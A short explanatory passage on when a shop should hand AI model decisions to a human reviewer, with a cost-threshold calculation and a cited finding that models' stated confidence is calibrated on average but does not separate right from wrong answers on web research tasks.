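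A person should make the decision if an answer still fails after a fixed number of retries, if the choice changes with the order of the options, or if a mistake would be expensive. If a review costs €2 and a wrong decision costs €40 on average, a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 2/40, or 5%, assuming the reviewer gets it right.

That chance is hard to estimate for a single case. Rabanser and colleagues asked models how confident they were after each task. Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better than earlier models' did, but on the web research tasks it was no better at separating successes from failures. If a model reports 80% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time, its confidence is correct on average, but the shop can't use it to decide which cases to review. Before relying on a cutoff, the shop should check on its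 own test cases that wrong choices come with lower confidence than right ones.
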